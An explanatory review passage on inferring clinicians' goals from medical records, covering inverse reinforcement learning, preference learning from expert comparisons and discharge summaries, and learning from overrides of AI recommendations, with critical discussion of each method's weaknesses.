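### Dropping the unusual cases

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, rely on the majority of records. They fit a reward to all the records with maximum entropy IRL, remove the patients whose treatment fell furthest short of the best treatment under that reward, and fit the reward again to the remaining records. They applied this method to 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis from MIMIC-IV.

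For each decision, the algorithm calculates the average reward of the patient's next state under the treatment given, $r_{\text{sel}}$, and under the treatment that the first reward rates highest, $r_{\text{opt}}$. A patient with $n$ decisions gets the score

$$C=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}e^{\,r_{\text{sel}}(t)-r_{\text{opt}}(t)}\right)^{1/n}$$

Each patient's score is the exponential of minus the average shortfall. If three of four decisions match the top-rated treatment and the other falls short by 0.4, the average shortfall is 0.1 and the score is 0.90. In the main analysis, Bovenzi and colleagues dropped the half of the patients with the lowest scores. They dropped whole patients instead of single decisions because they expected a patient with a few detectable errors to have others that the algorithm couldn't detect.

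The score reflects only the next step, which is a drawback for treatments that work slowly. An antibiotic may hardly change a sepsis patient's next state, so the algorithm could count a good prescription as a poor one.

If the dropped patients had received worse care, more of them might have died. Bovenzi and colleagues found no sign of this, with p-values of 0.29 for hypotension and 0.51 for sepsis. With more than 2,000 patients in each half, the test would probably have detected a difference of four percentage points. They argue that death is a crude measure and suggest using length of stay or the return to normal vital signs instead. That is reasonable, but there is no independent evidence yet that the dropped decisions were worse. Patients with low scores tended to end in low-reward states, but that reward came from the same procedure as the scores.

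The results of refitting the rewards are also mixed. For hypotension, the 25 states with the lowest rewards became more abnormal after pruning, as one would hope. For example, their average lactate rose from 4.5 to 5.3. For sepsis, patients in the 25 states with the *highest* rewards were breathing 97% oxygen on average before pruning and 100% after it. Ordinary air contains 21%, and doctors usually give nearly pure oxygen only when the lungs are failing, so it is hard to believe that they were aiming for those states.

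Even if the algorithm worked perfectly, it would find the consensus, which may be wrong. Suppose 70% of doctors leave the breathing tube in too long. The first reward will favour waiting, and pruning will remove patients whose doctors extubated them on time, so the mistake will be even more common in the remaining records. Pruning can also remove patients who needed unusual treatment for a reason missing from the record. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that a poor first model can make the algorithm drop the wrong patients. They suggest fitting that model from several random starting points and dropping only patients who score badly every time. Repeated fitting would guard against an unstable first model, but not against an error that most clinicians share.

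They also compared demographic groups. In their detailed results, the shortfall from consensus treatment differed by race, insurance and marital status in hypotension, but there were no significant differences in sepsis. Their introduction reports the reverse, with uneven effects in sepsis and uniform ones in hypotension. The text and a table are also inconsistent about whether the hypotension result concerns insurance or language. Bovenzi and colleagues conclude that Black patients would benefit more than White patients from consensus treatment.

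That conclusion goes too far. The gap between Black and White patients was 0.0098 on a reward scale from −1 to 1, and nobody knows what such a gap means for a patient's health. White patients also made up 86% of the hypotension group, so the consensus comes mostly from their treatment.

### Ranking good and bad treatment

*Smart Imitator* uses medical rules to identify bad decisions instead of relying on the majority. In one version for sepsis, a four-hour step gets one point for each of three warning signs: a rise in the organ-failure score, a rise in lactate to above 2, and a fall in mean blood pressure to below 65. The decision counts as bad if the step has more points than the average for patients who started in a similar state. For diabetes, a decision counts as bad if both HbA1c and fasting blood sugar are higher at the next visit.

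The algorithm then builds three policies. It clones the bad decisions to get a "non-optimal" policy, and trains an "optimal" one to imitate the remaining decisions while avoiding the bad ones. The "suboptimal" policy is an equal blend of these two, so it doesn't correspond to any actual group of clinicians. Finally, the algorithm looks for a reward under which the optimal policy earns the most and the non-optimal one the least. It does this by comparing pairs of trajectories:

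$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)}+e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory, and the formula gives the probability that $\tau_i$ ranks above $\tau_j$. It applies the Boltzmann rule to whole courses of treatment instead of single decisions.

The labels don't need to be right every time. Suppose clinicians give treatment A to 80% of similar patients and treatment B to the rest, and warning signs follow A in 30% of cases and B in 60%. If decisions followed by warning signs are labelled "bad", A makes up two-thirds of the bad decisions because it is so common, but 88% of the others. This difference is enough for the algorithm to give A a higher reward. The labels become misleading if clinicians choose B for patients who look sicker in ways nobody recorded, because B will then seem to cause a deterioration that would have happened anyway.

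The researchers tested the method on 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV and 1,601 diabetes patients from a hospital in Singapore.

| | Sepsis: estimated mortality | Diabetes: HbA1c of 7% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21.4% | 73.6% |
| Best competing method | 14.8% | 66.4% |
| *Smart Imitator* | 11.9% | 58.2% |

No patient was treated using these policies. To estimate mortality, the researchers grouped recorded trajectories by expected return and calculated the death rate in each group. Patients with high expected returns may have been healthier to begin with, as may also be the case in Yu and Huang's sepsis estimates. The researchers' margin of error for the 11.9% figure, 0.01 percentage points, doesn't account for this.

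Their other measure, a form of importance sampling, casts doubt on the mortality estimates. The best competing sepsis method had an estimated mortality a third lower than the clinicians', but it scored 3.5 on this measure and the clinicians scored 9.4. *Smart Imitator* did best on both measures, scoring 20.4 on importance sampling. However, that score had an effective sample size of only 860, compared with 37,915 for the clinicians' policy.

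The sepsis policies also recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave, while Yu and Huang's generally used about 35% less. Both teams estimated that their policies would save lives. The patients and methods differ, but it seems unlikely that both changes would help sepsis patients in the same hospital.

The reward may be useful for treatment, but it is weak evidence of what the recorded clinicians wanted, because it reflects rules that the researchers wrote with clinical experts. The researchers note that the reward was higher for patients who survived, although the algorithm never used survival as a label. This is expected because the reward is built from organ failure, lactate and blood pressure, which all help to predict death.

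### Modelling how clinicians fall short

A third approach keeps all the decisions and tries to describe the clinician's limitations. *Explaining by Imitating* (2023) uses *interpretable policy learning* to describe how a clinician updates her beliefs about the patient after each observation, and how those beliefs then lead to an action. An analyst can then describe a doctor as, say, ordering a scan once she thinks the chance of dementia exceeds 30%, without inferring a reward.

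*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) reverses the usual IRL question. The analyst specifies the reward that clinicians should pursue, and the algorithm infers how their behaviour departs from it. The paper's example has three parameters. *Flexibility* is how strongly choices respond to their expected value instead of following a default, and works much like β. *Optimism* is how far beliefs about the world lean towards favourable possibilities. *Adaptivity* concerns how readily the clinician revises her beliefs about the patient.

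They used a simulated diagnosis problem to show why this might be useful. Half the patients have a disease, each test is 70% accurate, and the doctor can keep testing or announce a diagnosis. Each test subtracts 1 from the doctor's score, a correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 36. After two positive tests, the probability of disease is 84%. An unbiased doctor waits for a third, which raises it to 93%, before diagnosing the disease.

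Two biased doctors stop testing after a second positive test. One overreacts to the evidence. If she believed the tests were 80% accurate, for instance, she would put the probability at 94% after two positives. The other interprets the evidence correctly but needs less of it to stop.

Bayesian IRL couldn't distinguish these two doctors. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a correct one, but the algorithm estimated 2.7 for the first doctor and 2.6 for the second, each within about 0.3. These estimates made both doctors seem less concerned about mistakes than they were. The new model did separate the two biases, but it was given the correct reward and the formulas for bias that had generated the decisions.

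Jarrett and colleagues also analysed MRI orders for 1,737 people in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. They set the penalty for a scan at 1 and the reward for reaching more than 90% certainty about a diagnosis at 2.5. On a scale where zero is neutral, clinicians' optimism was 0.26 across all patients, but below 0.002 for women, people over 75 and carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Jarrett and colleagues point out that these are known risk factors, so greater caution would make medical sense.

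The method's weak point is that it holds the reward fixed across patients. If clinicians considered a scan more worthwhile for older patients, the extra scans would appear in the model as a difference in beliefs or consistency. The method can therefore mistake a preference for a false belief, whereas ordinary IRL can make the opposite mistake. Some scans may also have followed the study's protocol instead of a clinician's judgement. Jarrett and colleagues describe their parameters as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour, not an account of what happens in a clinician's head.

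### When clinicians want different things

An algorithm that fits a single reward to every doctor's decisions can get the wrong answer even if those decisions are flawless. Suppose half the doctors in a unit think a reintubation is as bad as 5 days on the ventilator and the other half think it is as bad as 20. For the patient with a reintubation risk of 20% today and 10% tomorrow, the first group extubates today and the second waits. An analyst who pools their records sees an even split and concludes that the doctors consider a reintubation as bad as 10 days, though none of them does.

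A *mixture model* allows for several groups, each with its own reward. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, combine such a model with a search for constraints that all the groups share. Their algorithm alternates between three steps:

1. Calculate the probability that each trajectory came from each group. If the groups are equally common, and a trajectory has a likelihood of 0.02 under the first group's reward and 0.08 under the second's, it belongs to the second with a probability of 80%.
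2. Update each group's reward with maximum entropy IRL, counting this trajectory as 0.2 of a case for the first group and 0.8 for the second.
3. Look at states that no trajectory visited, and mark a state as forbidden if doing so makes the recorded trajectories sufficiently more likely.

Separating constraints from goals would be useful in medicine. A doctor may never prescribe a certain drug because she dislikes its side effects or because the hospital does not allow it, and only the first reason belongs in her reward function.

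So far the method has been tested only on a grid of 36 squares, with 20 demonstrations. Half came from an agent that preferred grass and half from one that preferred rocks, and neither could cross water. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither agent had happened to visit. Such errors would be hard to avoid with hospital records, because a drug combination that never appears may be forbidden, or no patient may have needed it.

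The assumption that each trajectory comes from one kind of expert is also less plausible in intensive care, where several doctors usually treat the same patient. If the algorithm found two clear groups in hospital data, they might be two kinds of patient rather than two kinds of doctor. Knowing who made each decision would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Clinicians and patients can disagree too. Templin and colleagues ran a simulation in which an algorithm learned how to weight feedback from physicians against feedback from the community. It gave physicians more weight when the community's feedback became noisier, and the community more weight when the physicians' feedback became more biased. The weights therefore depended on the quality of the data, whereas resolving a real disagreement about whether to continue life support would require a judgement about whose wishes should count.

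### When priorities change

Doctors' priorities can also change as new evidence appears or as they gain experience. Databases such as MIMIC-IV span many years, so pooling all the records can mix different priorities, just as pooling two groups of doctors can.

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) presents a way to infer how behaviour changes over time and applies it to US liver transplant records. A *contextual bandit* is a simpler model than an MDP. The decision-maker sees the current situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, but the choice doesn't affect which situation comes next. The method treats clinicians as still learning, so the importance they seem to attach to each patient feature can change from year to year.

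The method's developers do not claim to identify clinicians' real intentions. A change in the inferred weights could mean that doctors came to value something more, that they learned it predicts survival better than they had thought, or that a new allocation rule took effect. If the weights change abruptly on the date a rule takes effect, the rule is the most likely explanation.

The bandit model suits organ allocation better than intensive care, where today's treatment affects the patient's condition tomorrow. To allow for changing preferences in intensive care, an IRL analyst could fit a separate reward to each period, but each estimate would then be based on fewer decisions and be less certain.

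### Learning from comparisons

Researchers can ask experts which of two courses of treatment was better, instead of inferring goals from what clinicians did. The method then relies on the experts' judgement rather than on the treatment having been near-optimal.

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, add a different idea about how goals combine. With a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one goal always makes up for a loss on another. In a *lexicographic* order, which works like the order of words in a dictionary, the second goal matters only when the options are about equal on the first. In their model, the probability that one option is clearly better than another on goal $i$ is

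$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_i(\Delta_i-\varepsilon_i)}}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is its advantage on that goal, $\varepsilon_i$ is the smallest difference that matters, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently the judge applies the rule. If neither option is clearly better, the comparison moves on to the next goal.

They first tested the method on simulated chemotherapy. The goals were to keep the average white blood cell count above a safe level and, as a lower priority, to shrink the tumour. The simulated clinicians chose at random half the time. The last column of the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the expert would prefer the learned policy's result to the clinicians'.

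| Method | Expert's comparisons predicted | Preferred to clinicians' treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, from the clinicians' decisions | 88.1% | 65.6% |
| One reward, from the expert's comparisons | 89.1% | 65.7% |
| Ordered rewards, from the expert's comparisons | 92.4% | 71.5% |
| Best possible policy | n/a | 75.1% |

Replacing the decisions with comparisons made almost no difference to the policy, and most of the improvement came from ordering the goals. The simulated expert did order the goals, so the test favoured that approach. The clinicians' mistakes were also random, the kind that Bayesian IRL handles best. Comparisons might help much more if clinicians shared a false belief that the experts did not hold.

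The second test used real data on the allocation of livers in the United States, with 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs. Hüyük and colleagues treated each allocation as a preference for the recipient over everyone else then waiting, so they got about 2.45 million comparisons without asking anyone to make them. Each patient had two scores: *need*, based on how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and *benefit*, the number of days the transplant would add.

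With a single reward, one day of need counted as much as 1.6 days of benefit, so a large enough benefit could outweigh any difference in need. The ordered rewards put need first. If two patients differed in need by more than about 65 days, the needier one got the liver regardless of benefit. For smaller differences in need, benefit began to matter when it differed by about 34 days.

This agrees with how the system works. Livers are first offered according to a score for how sick the patient is, and clinicians can decline an offer and wait for a more suitable organ. The priority on need may therefore come from the allocation rules rather than from clinicians' preferences. The 2.45 million comparisons are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each liver contributes about 600 of them, all with the same winner.

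### Learning from discharge summaries

Expert comparisons are expensive, so *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (April 2026) used judgements that hospitals already had. A language model read the discharge summaries for 25,370 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV and scored each course of illness from 1, for a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for a good recovery. It also rated how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons between patients and fitted a reward with the same formula as *Smart Imitator*, giving more weight to informative summaries and large differences in score.

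Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. Agreement was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model can evidently apply the scoring scheme about as well as a clinician.

But the researchers wrote the scheme, and they instructed the model to rank every survivor, including those who leave for a hospice or will depend on a ventilator, above every patient who died. Some patients and doctors would disagree with that order. The reward therefore reflects the researchers' priorities, applied to events that clinicians chose to write down. To learn the clinicians' priorities, the researchers could have asked them to rank the cases without a scheme.

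The reward tracked recovery better than one based only on survival. Its correlation with the days patients spent alive and without organ support in the first week was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the survival reward. When the researchers shuffled the scores among patients as a check, the correlation almost disappeared. Some of the advantage comes from the design, though, because the researchers instructed the model to consider organ failure and where patients went after discharge.

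The researchers then trained a treatment policy on the reward. Patients whose treatment differed more from its recommendations died more often and took longer to come out of shock. The pattern also appeared, though more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. They adjusted for age and several measures of illness, and describe the results as associations. As with the earlier ventilation policy, the pattern may arise because the sickest patients' treatment is harder to predict.

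Scoring outcomes instead of decisions can also give two equally well-treated patients very different scores because one was much sicker on arrival. The learned reward penalised high doses of fluids and vasopressors in patients with low organ-failure scores. Such doses may be harmful, or doctors may have given them to patients who looked worse than their scores. A doctor comparing two summaries could try to allow for differences in how sick the patients were, but the model was told to rate the absolute quality of the outcome.

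### Learning from rejected AI advice

As hospitals start to use AI recommendations, their records will also show when clinicians reject them. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose treating each *override* as a preference for what the clinician did over what the system recommended. Overrides have an advantage over ordinary treatment records because the analyst knows at least one alternative that the clinician was shown. The proposal, from April 2026, comes from work on managing chronic diseases, and Singh and colleagues say that tests of its predictions are under way.

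A clinician who overrides a recommendation isn't always expressing a preference about treatment. The main example is a system that recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure.

| Reason for the override | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing from the record | The patient has stopped taking other medicines | The description of the patient |
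| Medical disagreement | The patient's potassium is too high | The reward |
| Lack of time or staff | The doctor will discuss it next week | Nothing |
| A local rule | A cardiologist has to approve the drug | The description of the clinic |
| Lack of skill or confidence | The clinician has never started this drug | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

Nobody labels overrides with these reasons, so the algorithm has to infer them from patterns. Singh and colleagues give each clinician a skill level κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. The probability that the clinician prefers action $a'$ to the recommendation $r$ is then

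$$P(a'\succ r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1\kappa)\,[R(a')-R(r)]}}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality with a β that rises with skill, so decisions by skilled clinicians have more influence on the reward.

The aim is to avoid what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*. Suppose the drug is right for a group of patients, but 35 of 50 clinicians override the recommendation because they have never started a patient on it. An algorithm that counts every clinician equally will learn that the drug is a bad choice and stop recommending it. For the 15 acceptances to outweigh the 35 overrides, each acceptance has to count more than 2.3 times as much as an override.

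The difficulty is measuring skill. The algorithm estimates a clinician's skill from how well the current reward predicts her decisions, then uses that estimate to update the reward. A clinician who is right when the reward is wrong will therefore look unskilled, and her overrides will count for less. Pruning has a similar problem, because a correct minority looks like a source of error.

Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity. They propose testing the finished reward against patients' outcomes and starting again if the actions it favours are associated with worse results. They add that this requires careful causal analysis, because a patient who goes into hospital after an override might have done so anyway. The weighting strengthens any bias that skilled clinicians share. A clinician who accepts nearly every recommendation without thinking also seems to endorse the system, at least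 until enough outcomes are known.

The system's own behaviour can also hide its mistakes. If it wrongly learns that a treatment is bad, it stops recommending the treatment, and clinicians have nothing to accept or override. The override rate falls, so the system appears to be improving. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing back low-rated recommendations, testing them on cases kept aside, and monitoring what the system has stopped recommending.
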